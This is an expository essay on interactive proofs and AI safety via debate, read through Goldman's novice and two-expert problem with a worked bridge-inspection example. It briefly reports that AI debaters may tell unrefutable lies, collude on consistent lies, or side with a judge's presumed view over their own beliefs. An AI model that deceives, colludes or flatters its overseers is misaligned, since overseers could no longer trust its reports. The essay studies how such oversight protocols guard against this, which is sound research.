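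Each product can double the degree of the polynomial in the remaining variables, a problem that sumcheck doesn't have. After thirty products the degree could exceed a billion, and the prover's message would be too long for the verifier to read. Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables. Alexander Shen soon found a simpler method. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing a² or any higher power of a with a itself leaves the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 unchanged, so Shen added rounds in which the prover makes this replacement and the verifier tests it at a random point.

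No protocol with a single prover can verify claims outside PSPACE. A computer with a polynomial amount of memory can go through every possible conversation and work out the best chance that any prover has of persuading the verifier. That chance is high if the claim is true and low if it is false, so the computer can decide whether the claim is true without a prover.

In *Lecture 14*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) compare the verifier to a player in a game and note that a player who moves at random is as useful for this purpose as a clever one. A player can show by playing that she has a forced win only if her opponent plays perfectly. A novice can't do that, but he can choose moves at random as well as anyone.

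The theorem requires much more of the expert. To prove that a map has no three-colouring, the prover in these protocols must answer counting questions that seem far harder than the original question. Lund and colleagues asked whether a prover who can answer only questions of the original kind could still give the proof, and left this open. An expert who knows that the claim is true may therefore be unable to answer the questions needed to prove it.

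This problem does not arise for permanents, because the prover only has to answer questions about other permanents. Someone with a program for calculating permanents can therefore use it as the prover. Lund and colleagues point out that the user will then learn, with high confidence, either that the program's answer is right or that the program makes mistakes.

The verifier also needs an exact formula. In the example he had to calculate g(2, 3, 6), although only 0 and 1 stand for false and true. Someone who can judge whether a statement is true still can't say what follows if its truth value is 6. For a similar reason, the theorem fails when the parties must consult an oracle, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The verifier therefore can't use this method to check a medical diagnosis, for example, unless someone first reduces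 it to a calculation.

### What the verifier can pass on to others

After twenty rounds, the colour-blind man is confident that the two balls differ in colour, but he still doesn't know which one is red. Cryptographers call a proof *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. They test this by asking whether the verifier could have produced the record of the conversation alone. The colour-blind man could, by tossing a coin twenty times and writing the right answer after each toss.

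For the same reason, his record is worthless to anyone else. If he shows it to his colour-blind brother, the brother cannot tell whether the friend gave those answers or the man made them up.

Plain sumcheck is not zero-knowledge, as ZKProof (2020) notes, because the prover's polynomials contain sums that the verifier could not have worked out. Cryptography can hide these sums. Lund and colleagues infer from Shamir's theorem that every claim in PSPACE has a zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A player could then convince a novice that she has a forced win without revealing anything about how to play.

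A record of an ordinary sumcheck conversation is no better as evidence for a third party, even though the conversation is not zero-knowledge. Suppose someone wants to forge a proof that the sum in the example is 13. He writes down the cleverer liar's polynomial, 59a³ + 48a² + 5a + 1, and the supposedly random number 2, then copies the rest of the honest conversation. At a = 2 the false polynomial gives 69, as the true one does, so every check succeeds. The forgery works because he chose the number before the polynomial, and a third party can't tell from the record which came first.

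Thaler contrasts this with a written proof, which the verifier can copy and hand to anybody. In an interactive proof, the verifier's confidence depends on knowing that the prover could not foresee his questions. An onlooker who watched him toss the coins can share that confidence, unless she suspects that the verifier and the prover are working together. If the colour-blind man tells his brother that the test succeeded, the brother has to decide whether to trust him, as he would with any other witness.

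A technique that cryptographers call the Fiat–Shamir transformation avoids this problem. It replaces the verifier's coin tosses with numbers computed from the prover's own messages by a fixed scrambling procedure. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, so the proof no longer depends on the verifier's word. But the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, since an unlimited prover could try different messages until the procedure produced a convenient number.

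### Whether a random check can count as proof

Philosophers have discussed this kind of evidence mainly through a simpler case, in which a mathematician working alone tests whether a large number n is prime. In Michael Rabin's test, she picks smaller numbers at random and checks each for a property that it can have only if n is not prime. A number with this property is called a witness. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses, so the chance of finding none in k picks is at most 1/4ᵏ. For twenty picks, that is less than one in a trillion.

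Mathematicians use such tests in practice but do not accept them as proofs. Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no good epistemic reason for this, and extended the argument in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002). Showing that no number from 2 up to the square root of n divides n is a deductive proof that n is prime. For a twenty-digit number, this can take billions of divisions, and a mistake is possible in each. Rabin's test needs so few calculations that its total risk of error can be lower. Mathematicians also accept long deductive proofs that may well contain errors. Alfred Kempe's "proof" that four colours are enough for any flat map stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw.

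Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, grants all this but argues that Fallis overlooked a difference. A proof is *transferable* if a competent reader can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Rabin's test lacks this property. Even if n is not prime, up to a quarter of the smaller numbers may be non-witnesses, so a dishonest author could publish a list of a hundred non-witnesses and claim she picked them at random.

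Making everyone use the same published list of random digits doesn't help, because an author who is free to choose n could look for one that happens to pass. Easwaran regards transferability as a virtue for a community, not for an individual. The mathematician who ran the test honestly has excellent evidence, but her readers must take her word for it. Fallis later acknowledged, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, that he had considered only the goals of individuals.

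Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that readers need not trust the author's list, because they can pick their own numbers and run the test again. The particular numbers the author used are not part of the mathematics. Easwaran had anticipated this reply and answered that readers would then have new evidence, not the author's proof. Jackson objects that readers of ordinary proofs also fill in gaps in their own ways. Two mathematicians may use different methods to convince themselves that 3/10 is less than 4/13, and nobody concludes that one of them lacks the proof.

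Jackson seems to be right about prime numbers, where a reader needs only a computer to repeat the test. Interactive proofs are a harder case, because the reader also needs the prover. The colour-blind man's brother cannot repeat the experiment if the friend has moved away. Lund and colleagues use the term "publishable proofs" for those that someone can write down now and others can check at random years later without the prover's help. These proofs consist of a single message, and most theorists believe they work only for claims in NP. Interaction lets a novice check claims far beyond NP, but only while an expert is still willing to answer his questions.

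Another objection is that even the verifier may not *know* that the claim is true. A man who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that he knows this before the draw. Hamami argues in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions* that anyone who accepts knowledge from probabilistic proofs must accept it about lottery tickets too. Easwaran had already pointed to a difference between the two cases. The ticket holder would have exactly the same evidence if his ticket were the winner, but if the two balls were the same colour, the friend would almost certainly have given a wrong answer by now. The colour-blind man is therefore in a better position than the ticket holder, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

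For some claims, mathematicians may have to choose between a random check and no proof at all. Fallis mentions a few who want to change the rules for this reason, since some deductive proofs would be too long for any person or computer to produce. The obvious written proof of a forced win in a long game is one such proof. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that the resources a computation needs bear on what mathematical knowledge is. He argues against the attitude that a proof's length is only a practical matter as long as the proof exists in principle. The case of novice and prover supports him, because a novice with unlimited time could add up all 2¹⁰⁰ terms of a sum himself and would not need an expert.

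## Two competing experts: why debate reaches PSPACE

Two players, Alice and Bob, play a game with the formula

(x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z)

Alice sets x to true or false, then Bob sets y, then Alice sets z. Alice wins if the formula is true; otherwise Bob wins. A judge who can't plan a move in this game can still name the winner, because he only has to check three short brackets.

Alice has a forced win. She makes x true, which takes care of the first bracket. The other two brackets are both true exactly when z and y are the same, so she waits for Bob's choice and copies it. If she makes x false instead, Bob makes y false, and the first bracket fails whatever she does next. These are all the possible games:

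| x | y | z | x or y | not y or z | y or not z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true | Alice |
| true | true | false | true | false | true | Bob |
| true | false | true | true | true | false | Bob |
| true | false | false | true | true | true | Alice |
| false | true | true | true | true | true | Alice |
| false | true | false | true | false | true | Bob |
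| false | false | true | false | true | false | Bob |
| false | false | false | false | true | true | Bob |

Alice wins only three of the eight games, so she would usually lose if both players moved at random, but she always wins with perfect play.

Alice has a forced win exactly when there is an x such that, for all y, there is a z that makes the formula true. Logicians call this statement a *fully quantified formula*, because every letter has a "there is" or a "for all". Alice picks the "there is" letters and Bob picks the "for all" letters. If the statement is false, Bob has a forced win. The order of the letters matters. The statement "There are an x and a z such that, for all y, the formula is true" is false, because Bob now moves last and can make y differ from z.

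So if Alice says a statement of this kind is true and Bob says it is false, they can settle the matter by playing. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way, with two systems arguing in front of a human judge. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many moves gives the right answer.

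The proof first turns any question in PSPACE, in polynomial time, into a fully quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters then play the game for that formula. With 100 letters there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible games, but the judge sees only one, of 100 moves, and evaluates the formula once. Irving and colleagues explain that the reason for the answer is the whole tree of possible arguments, but a single path through the tree is evidence about all of it if strong opponents chose that path.

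Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE either, because a computer that reuses its memory needs only polynomial space to work out which expert has a forced win. Therefore, the problems debate can decide are exactly those in PSPACE, written DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Halving the dispute

A computer with 100 bits of memory in all shows why every question in PSPACE can be turned into a game. Its memory can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so if it runs for more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps without finishing, it is stuck in a loop. Alice claims that the computer reaches the answer "yes" within 2¹⁰⁰ steps of its starting state. She can't write out all the steps, but she can write down the state halfway through.

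If her claim is false, then the claim about at least one of the two halves is false, whatever state she writes down. Bob picks that half, she names its midpoint, and they continue. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks against the computer's rules. If her claim is true, she names the real midpoint every time and Bob never finds a false half to pick. Each round has the form "there is a midpoint such that, for both halves, the claim holds", which is how the quantified formula arises.

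Irving and colleagues use the same trick to count prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are really 18:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 |
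| 63 | 1 | 0 | |

Alice eventually has to claim that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 9. Because her count includes one prime too many, she has to claim that some number is prime when it isn't. The judge does six additions and tests one number. To check a count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, he would need 100 rounds, while the best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2⁵⁰ steps.

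Without Bob, the judge would have to guess which half contains the lie. He would need to guess right six times in a row to reach 63, a chance of 1 in 64, and for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ the chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. This is why the sumcheck protocol needs polynomials. A false polynomial is wrong at nearly every point, so a random question almost always exposes it. With Bob, the judge needs neither polynomials nor coins, because Bob knows where the lie is and wants to point to it.

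But Bob has to play well. If he challenges the range 0–31, where Alice's count of 11 is correct, she wins even though her overall claim is false. Assuming *optimal play* rules out this mistake. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an online catalogue of methods for supervising AI, notes that if the judge counts only what he can verify himself, debate drops from PSPACE to NP.

Irving and colleagues call their use of complexity classes an analogy and don't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. One commenter on the catalogue argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, nobody can build the perfect debaters, so a safety argument about them doesn't cover the debaters people can build. Another replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful. That seems right, but its use is modest. The theorem shows that the rules of the game favour the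 truth, but not how good the players must be for the truth to win.

The same discussion showed that "polynomial time" only loosely describes what a person can do. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is hard in general, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though that problem is in P.

### Alternation, the older form of the theorem

The mathematics is much older than the name "debate". In the 1970s, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that deciding whether a fully quantified formula is true is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer described an imaginary machine that can split into several branches at each step. At an "existential" step, the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts. At a "universal" step, it accepts only if every branch does. Machines with only existential steps can decide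 exactly the problems in NP in polynomial time. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that adding universal steps extends this to exactly the problems in PSPACE. The halving argument shows that the machine can decide every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, and the reuse of memory shows that any problem it decides in that time is in PSPACE.

*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a survey of Stockmeyer's work, describes alternation as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time judge decides who wins. The debate theorem uses essentially the same game.

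Fixing the number of moves gives smaller classes. Meyer and Stockmeyer wanted to know how hard it is to tell whether a logical formula is the shortest of all those equivalent to it. To argue that a formula is not the shortest, Alice writes down a shorter one that she says is equivalent, and Bob looks for a setting of the variables at which the two disagree. The judge then evaluates both formulas at that setting, so this debate has two moves. With no moves, the judge answers alone and can settle only questions in P. One move by Alice gives NP, two moves give the next level up, and so on through the *polynomial hierarchy*. Debate reaches PSPACE when the number of moves may grow with the length of the question.

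In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz reached the same class with a different model. Their verifier consults an all-powerful adviser, but an adversary can corrupt some, though not all, of the messages. Without using randomness, this verifier can check exactly the problems in PSPACE. It is in much the same position as a judge who hears one honest expert and one dishonest expert and doesn't know which is which.

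Irving and colleagues added a human judge. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer. The debate therefore follows one line of argument rather than listing everything that bears on the choice.

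All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Perfect play makes the claim true in the formula game, but whether it holds for people arguing about holidays is an empirical question. The claim fails when nobody can show the judge the decisive fact, as when two debaters disagree about whether a coin landed heads and the judge can't see the coin.

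### Why a human judge calls for a second expert

So far the judge's last step has been a calculation. Suppose it is instead a question for human judgement, such as whether a sentence is libellous. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) models this by treating a plan written in ordinary language as the program and each question put to a person as a query to an oracle.

The proof of the debate theorem also works with an oracle, because it doesn't depend on what the oracle computes. Alice and Bob make their moves, and the judge asks the oracle the last question. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) gives a two-word proof, "By simulation", that debate equals PSPACE for every oracle.

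Sumcheck fails here because it needs answers for values like 6, and the oracle only takes true and false as inputs. Shamir's proof therefore doesn't work with an oracle, and *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that no other proof of his theorem can get around the problem.

Their example is a box that answers yes or no to every string of zeros and ones. Suppose a single prover claims that the box answers yes to an odd number of the strings of length 100, and the verifier has time to ask the box about a million of them. There are more than 10³⁰ such strings, so he must ask about at least one of them with probability less than one in 10²⁴. Changing the box's answer to that string makes the number of yeses even, so the claim becomes false and the verifier should reject it. But the prover can carry on exactly as before, and the verifier will almost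 never notice the difference. If he accepted the true claim with probability 2/3, he accepts the false one with almost the same probability, but soundness allows only 1/3.

Two debaters can settle the question in 100 rounds, with the judge asking the box about only one string. Alice says whether the number of yeses is odd or even for the whole set and for each half. If she is wrong about the whole, she is wrong about a half, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the chosen half until one string is left, which the judge checks with the box. A lone verifier has almost no chance of finding the altered string, but Bob can direct the judge to it.

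Chang and colleagues also proved that, with almost any oracle, a single prover cannot even prove every claim of the form "there are no exceptions". For example, an expert might claim that nothing in an enormous archive would strike a certain reader as libellous. The reader can sample a few pages, but she will probably miss a single bad sentence. A rival expert who has found the sentence only needs to show it to her.

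Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, is true without an oracle but false with nearly all of them. It is therefore a counterexample to Charles Bennett and John Gill's conjecture that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without any oracle. One expert is enough if someone can write out the whole question as a formula, but a second becomes necessary when part of the question is a black box.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team has turned this into a general rule that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team calls the rule a heuristic because it has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and it accepts that someone may find an application that breaks the rule. The rule also gives only a necessary condition. An oracle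 represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the debaters, so a protocol can relativise and still require more of the honest expert than any real expert could do.

Larger classes show the same pattern. A proof system that relies on polynomials has a counterpart that works with any oracle, but the counterpart needs provers who compete:

| Class of questions | If the verifier has a complete formula | If the question involves an oracle |
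|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP: "yes" answers have a written proof, which may be exponentially long | Two provers who cannot talk to each other | Two competing provers, each of whom can question copies of the other |
| RE: some program would eventually confirm a "yes", however long it took | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

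In the NEXP row, each copy answers without knowing what the others have said, so a prover who makes up answers as she goes will contradict herself. Keeping the copies separate is easy with software but very hard with human experts. The RE row is only of theoretical interest, because it requires a table of unlimited size.

Debate requires one of the two provers to argue for the right answer. Guan and colleagues object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the experts can be trusted. Their paper and *How to Avoid Debate* give protocols that work with an oracle and a single expert, but only for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a few of the oracle's answers change. Determining whether the number of yes answers is odd or even is not robust, because changing any one answer changes the result.

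### How little the judge has to read

A debate can still be long, and a human judge's time is limited. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge can read, from the question and the debate together, with the honest side still able to force the right verdict.

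The number is small because the debaters can also argue about the judge's own calculation. After the debate, Alice writes out every operation the judge would have performed to reach a verdict, with its result. If there is a mistake, Bob points to it. The judge reads which operation Bob means, then its two inputs and Alice's result, and checks that one operation. If Alice's own calculation shows that she lost, Bob points to the last line. For a calculation with m operations, the judge reads about log₂ m bits to find the operation and three more to check it, which comes to 23 bits for a million operations.

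In the three-letter game, the trick makes the judge read more. Evaluating that formula takes seven operations, so he would read three bits to find the operation to check and three more to check it, when he could have just read the three moves.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a question n bits long, the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added advice string of polynomial length for each question length. So if debate can settle a problem efficiently, the judge needs to read very little to decide it.

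The judge can't do much better than that. Suppose he reads ℓ bits, and what he has read so far decides where he looks next. There is one place he could look first, at most two he could look second, at most four he could look third, and so on, for a total of fewer than 2^ℓ places. If every bit of the question can affect the answer, he must be able to reach all n of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n.

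For a question of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20 queries. That is the lower limit, and the number the method needs depends on the length of the judge's calculation. If judging a question of n bits takes n² operations, the calculation takes 10¹² operations, but the judge still reads only about 43 bits. Closing the gap between the lower limit and what the method needs may be very hard. A proof that some problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that any circuit for it has at least 8n logic gates, and the best such bound the paper cites is about 5n.

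In an earlier paper, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter who is too busy to follow a debate between two candidates. If the candidates use the right format, she can work out who won, with high probability, from a few randomly chosen sound bites. The number of bits she reads from the debate stays the same however long the question is. This count leaves out the question, which she may read in full, so the result is consistent with that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They count the bits of the question too, and show that tossing coins then saves the judge at most about three bits compared with log₂ n.

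Reading only a few bits of the debate is no longer enough once an oracle is added. Russell and Sundaram proved that, with a random oracle, a judge who may read only n, n², or any other fixed power of n bits of the debate cannot decide every problem in PSPACE. Suppose the question is whether the oracle accepts at least one password of a certain length, and that length is much greater than the number of bits the judge may read. Alice may know such a password and write it down, but the judge cannot read enough of it to try it on the oracle.

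The same problem affects the figure of 20 or 40 bits when the judge is a person. Bob can still narrow the dispute to one step, but if that step is "would a reasonable reader find this paragraph misleading?", the judge has to read the paragraph to answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how asking for human judgements changes the total. At best, the judge answers one question per debate, and the debaters decide how long it is.

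## Goldman's two-expert problem read as a debate game

A mayor has to decide whether to keep a bridge open to lorries. The road hangs from 40 steel bars, and the bridge counts as safe if every bar can carry at least twice the heaviest load that falls on it. One engineer, Evans, says the bridge is safe, and another, Ford, says it isn't. The mayor knows no engineering, so he faces Goldman's novice/2-expert problem. He can run the disagreement as a debate game.

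Evans's claim covers all 40 bars, so Ford has to pick one, and she picks bar 17. Evans replies that the heaviest load on bar 17 is 28 tonnes and that the bar can carry 60. Since 60 is more than twice 28, Ford has to dispute one of the two figures, and she disputes the 60. Evans explains that the bar is 20 millimetres thick and that bars of this type carry 3 tonnes for each millimetre. Ford answers that rust has made the bar thinner. The mayor takes a pair of callipers to the bridge and measures 17 millimetres. At 3 tonnes per millimetre, the bar can carry only 51 tonnes. It needs to carry 56, so Ford wins.

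The mayor took one measurement and did a little arithmetic. If Ford had disputed the load instead, Evans would have had to break it down into the weight of the road, the weight of the lorries and the share of each that falls on bar 17. If she had disputed the 3 tonnes, the engineers might have had to pull a sample of the steel apart in a testing machine while the mayor read the dial. For the game to work, every possible line of argument must end in something the mayor can check.

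| Goldman's problem | The debate game | The bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The novice | The judge | The mayor |
| Two rival experts | Two provers with opposite answers | Evans and Ford |
| The esoteric claim they disagree about | The root of the game tree | "Every bar is strong enough" |
| Esoteric statements in their arguments | Moves in the middle of the game | "Bar 17 can carry 60 tonnes" |
| An exoteric statement | The final step, which the judge checks | "Bar 17 is 20 millimetres thick" |

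The game may be able to handle esoteric statements that use words the novice doesn't know, as well as ones he understands but can't assess. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to one inference: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one left adjoint, so there is only one free functor. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. The critic must also say at the start where the *first* mistake in the proof is, so she can't move to another step each time an objection fails. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this example, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

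### From "she won" to "she is right"

A clever engineer might win an argument about a sound bridge, so Ford's victory does not prove by itself that the bridge is unsafe. To draw that conclusion, the mayor needs four premises:

1. The two answers exclude each other, and one of them is true.
2. The experts' interests are opposed, so that each gains only if the other loses.
3. The expert with the true answer plays optimally.
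4. The judge is right about the last step.

He can then argue by contradiction. Suppose that Ford won although the bridge is safe. Evans then had the true answer and could win by stating the true figure at every step, which would leave Ford nothing false to attack. Because Evans plays optimally, he would have done so, and a judge who is right about the last step would have named him the winner. But Ford won, so the bridge is not safe.

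This argument leaves out the experts' interests, which matter because an engineer may know the winning reply but have a reason to withhold it. Only the expert with the true answer has to want to win, but the mayor doesn't know which expert that is, so he needs both to want to win.

The argument also depends more on the loser's ability than on the winner's. Ford's victory is evidence because Evans would have beaten her if he had been right. Suppose Evans is incompetent and says 3 tonnes per millimetre when this steel carries 4. A 17-millimetre bar can then carry 68 tonnes, so bar 17 is strong enough, but Ford still wins because she has no reason to correct a mistake that helps her. If the mayor misreads 20 millimetres as 17, Ford also wins even though the bar is sound.

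*How to Avoid Debate* warns that three such conditions may be unrealistic when the experts are AI systems: both have proper incentives to debate, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful.

### Experts who are both wrong or talk past each other

Suppose the mayor asks for a weight limit instead of a yes or no. Evans says 40 tonnes, Ford says 26, and the correct limit is 18. Ford can refute Evans, but that shows only that his answer is wrong. A yes-or-no question removes this problem as long as somebody defends each answer. But if the mayor asks whether the bridge can carry a 26-tonne lorry, both engineers wrongly say yes, so there is no debate.

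Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and even choose the same one, so that nobody has to lie. If both start with a wrong answer, either could win by switching to the right one before the argument begins. That incentive works only if one of them knows the right answer and expects the judge to reward it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), language models that could choose a side tended to choose the judge's presumed view over their own prior belief, so if the judge is mistaken, both debaters may defend the mistake.

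Sometimes neither expert can know the answer. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits this, if she can defend the admission. Ford might say that nobody can tell whether the bridge is safe without testing the steel, and Evans would then have to show a way to tell. The judge has to balance rewarding such admissions against getting answers, because if claiming ignorance always wins, he never learns anything.

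The engineers may also mean different things by "safe". If Evans is thinking about cars this year and Ford is thinking about lorries over the next twenty years, both can be right, and the mayor can't learn from the result of the debate whether to close the bridge to lorries. He has to define the word first, for instance by requiring every bar to be able to carry twice its heaviest load. Choosing such a standard takes some engineering knowledge, so he could ask Evans and Ford to agree on the wording before either commits to an answer.

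### Shared errors and shared interests

Now suppose that bar 17 really is 20 millimetres thick. Both engineers learned from the same handbook that this steel carries 3 tonnes per millimetre, but the bridge is older than they think and its steel carries only 2. The bar can therefore carry 40 tonnes, not 60, and Ford is right that the bridge is unsafe. She could win by disputing the 3-tonne figure, but she believes it, so she disputes the thickness and loses.

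In this case the two answers are incompatible, one of them is true, and both engineers want to win. The false answer wins because Ford does not see her winning move. *Optimal play* therefore requires both skill in argument and that the expert with the true answer hold no error that would keep her from seeing the winning reply, including errors her whole profession shares.

Goldman describes two ways a whole discipline can become biased. A field that leaves out certain viewpoints may fail to collect some kinds of evidence or see why they matter. A research community may also exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders in order to attract funding. Experts who disagree on other questions can still share an interest like this. If Evans and Ford both earn their living from visual inspections, neither has much reason to tell the mayor that such inspections often miss rust.

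Evans and Ford could also make a deal. Suppose the town pays the winner £10,000 and the loser nothing, and a haulage company has promised Evans £100,000 if the bridge stays open. Evans offers Ford £30,000 to leave bar 17 alone. If she accepts, she gets £30,000 instead of £10,000, and Evans wins and has £80,000 after paying her, instead of nothing. So the town's prize makes their interests opposed only if it is larger than what they can gain together by cheating.

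Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea. The judge has no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could agree on a set of consistent lies.

Akoz and Samsonov (2023) treat collusion of this kind as bargaining over what a decision-maker will learn. If the interested parties cannot agree, the decision-maker gets the information that would come out without a deal, which may be what they reveal when they compete. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) give the example of opposition parties that fail to coordinate against a government and may also attack each other. In a zero-sum game, the parties would have nothing to bargain over.

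### Milgrom and Roberts on interested parties

Economists have studied judges in the mayor's position without assuming that the experts are perfect players. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, information is verifiable, so a party can withhold evidence but not falsify it.

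They found that the judge may not need competition if he reasons strategically, knows what there is to find out, and knows what the parties want. Suppose a survey has graded the bridge's rust from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and only Evans, who wants the bridge to stay open, has a copy. The mayor announces that he will assume grade 5 unless he sees the survey. Evans will then show it if the grade is better than 5, so if he shows nothing, the mayor's assumption is correct.

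A mayor who has never heard of the survey can't conclude anything from Evans's silence. A second engineer does not help if she also wants the bridge open, since she will keep quiet about a bad grade too. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for a judge who is poorly informed or unsophisticated. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for knowledge and strategic skill. If Ford has a copy of the survey and wants the bridge closed, Evans will show the grade if it is good and Ford will show it if it is bad. Competition can have the same effect if the judge is trying to serve the parties' welfare, as an arbitrator might.

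Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, allowed for speakers who can prove only some of what they say. They looked for rules that lead a judge to full and correct conclusions even if he knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. When he knows only that those preferences conflict, surprisingly little has to be provable. He might, for instance, believe Evans's account unless Ford proves some part of it false, which Ford can do without proving what the true account is.

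These results support the premise that the experts' interests must be opposed, but they solve only part of the novice's problem, because evidence helps a judge only if he can tell what it proves. A mayor who cannot interpret a rust survey gains little when both engineers hand him one. In the debate game, the evidence can be esoteric as long as the argument about it leads to a step the judge can check.

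### Winning compared with dialectical superiority

Goldman's novice notices which expert leaves points unanswered. By that measure, Evans might have beaten Ford if he had presented traffic counts, repair records and last year's inspection report, and she had ignored everything except the thickness of bar 17. Irving and colleagues point out that competitive debaters lose marks for points they fail to answer, but a player in the debate game can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. One weak bar makes the bridge unsafe, whatever the condition of the other 39. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find this rule unintuitive. A judge may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another point was misleading.

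The rule makes less sense when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence, none of them decisive. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) instead models debates in which the true state of the world limits the arguments each side can make. In one scenario, a politician listens to two economists and sets up a game that measures how many examples each had to choose from. If the truth leaves one economist with more, the politician can find that out without judging the economics. This is close to Goldman's test, except that the politician designs the contest so that having more to say is a sign of being right.

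Dialectical superiority is a sign of expertise, but when both engineers argue optimally, the result doesn't show which is the better expert. Both may be perfect, and Ford still wins because she has the true answer, just as the player with the winning position wins the game with seven counters.

Real experts are fallible, so a win may reflect skill as well as truth. The following figures are invented, and the mayor starts out thinking that each answer is equally likely. As with Goldman's second opinions, he has to compare how often Ford would win if she were right with how often she would win if she were wrong:

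| The two engineers | Ford wins if she is right | Ford wins if she is wrong | Mayor's confidence in Ford's answer after she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Equally good, but fallible | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Ford is the better debater | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Ford beats Evans every time | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The mayor therefore needs experts who are both good and evenly matched. Irving and colleagues make the same point about AI debaters, since one that is too strong may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Their solution is to have a system debate a copy of itself. The two copies are equally able, but they start with the same mistaken beliefs, which makes shared errors more likely. The mayor can't copy an engineer, but he could ask Evans and Ford to swap sides and debate again. If "unsafe" wins both times, the condition of the bridge is a more likely explanation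 than Ford's skill.

### What kind of reason the mayor has

The mayor has direct justification for believing that bar 17 is 17 millimetres thick, because he measured it. He has no direct justification for believing that the steel carries 3 tonnes per millimetre, but he accepts that figure because one of the engineers would have had a reason to correct it if it were wrong. Evans would have gained by giving a higher figure if it was too low, and Ford could have disputed it if it was too high.

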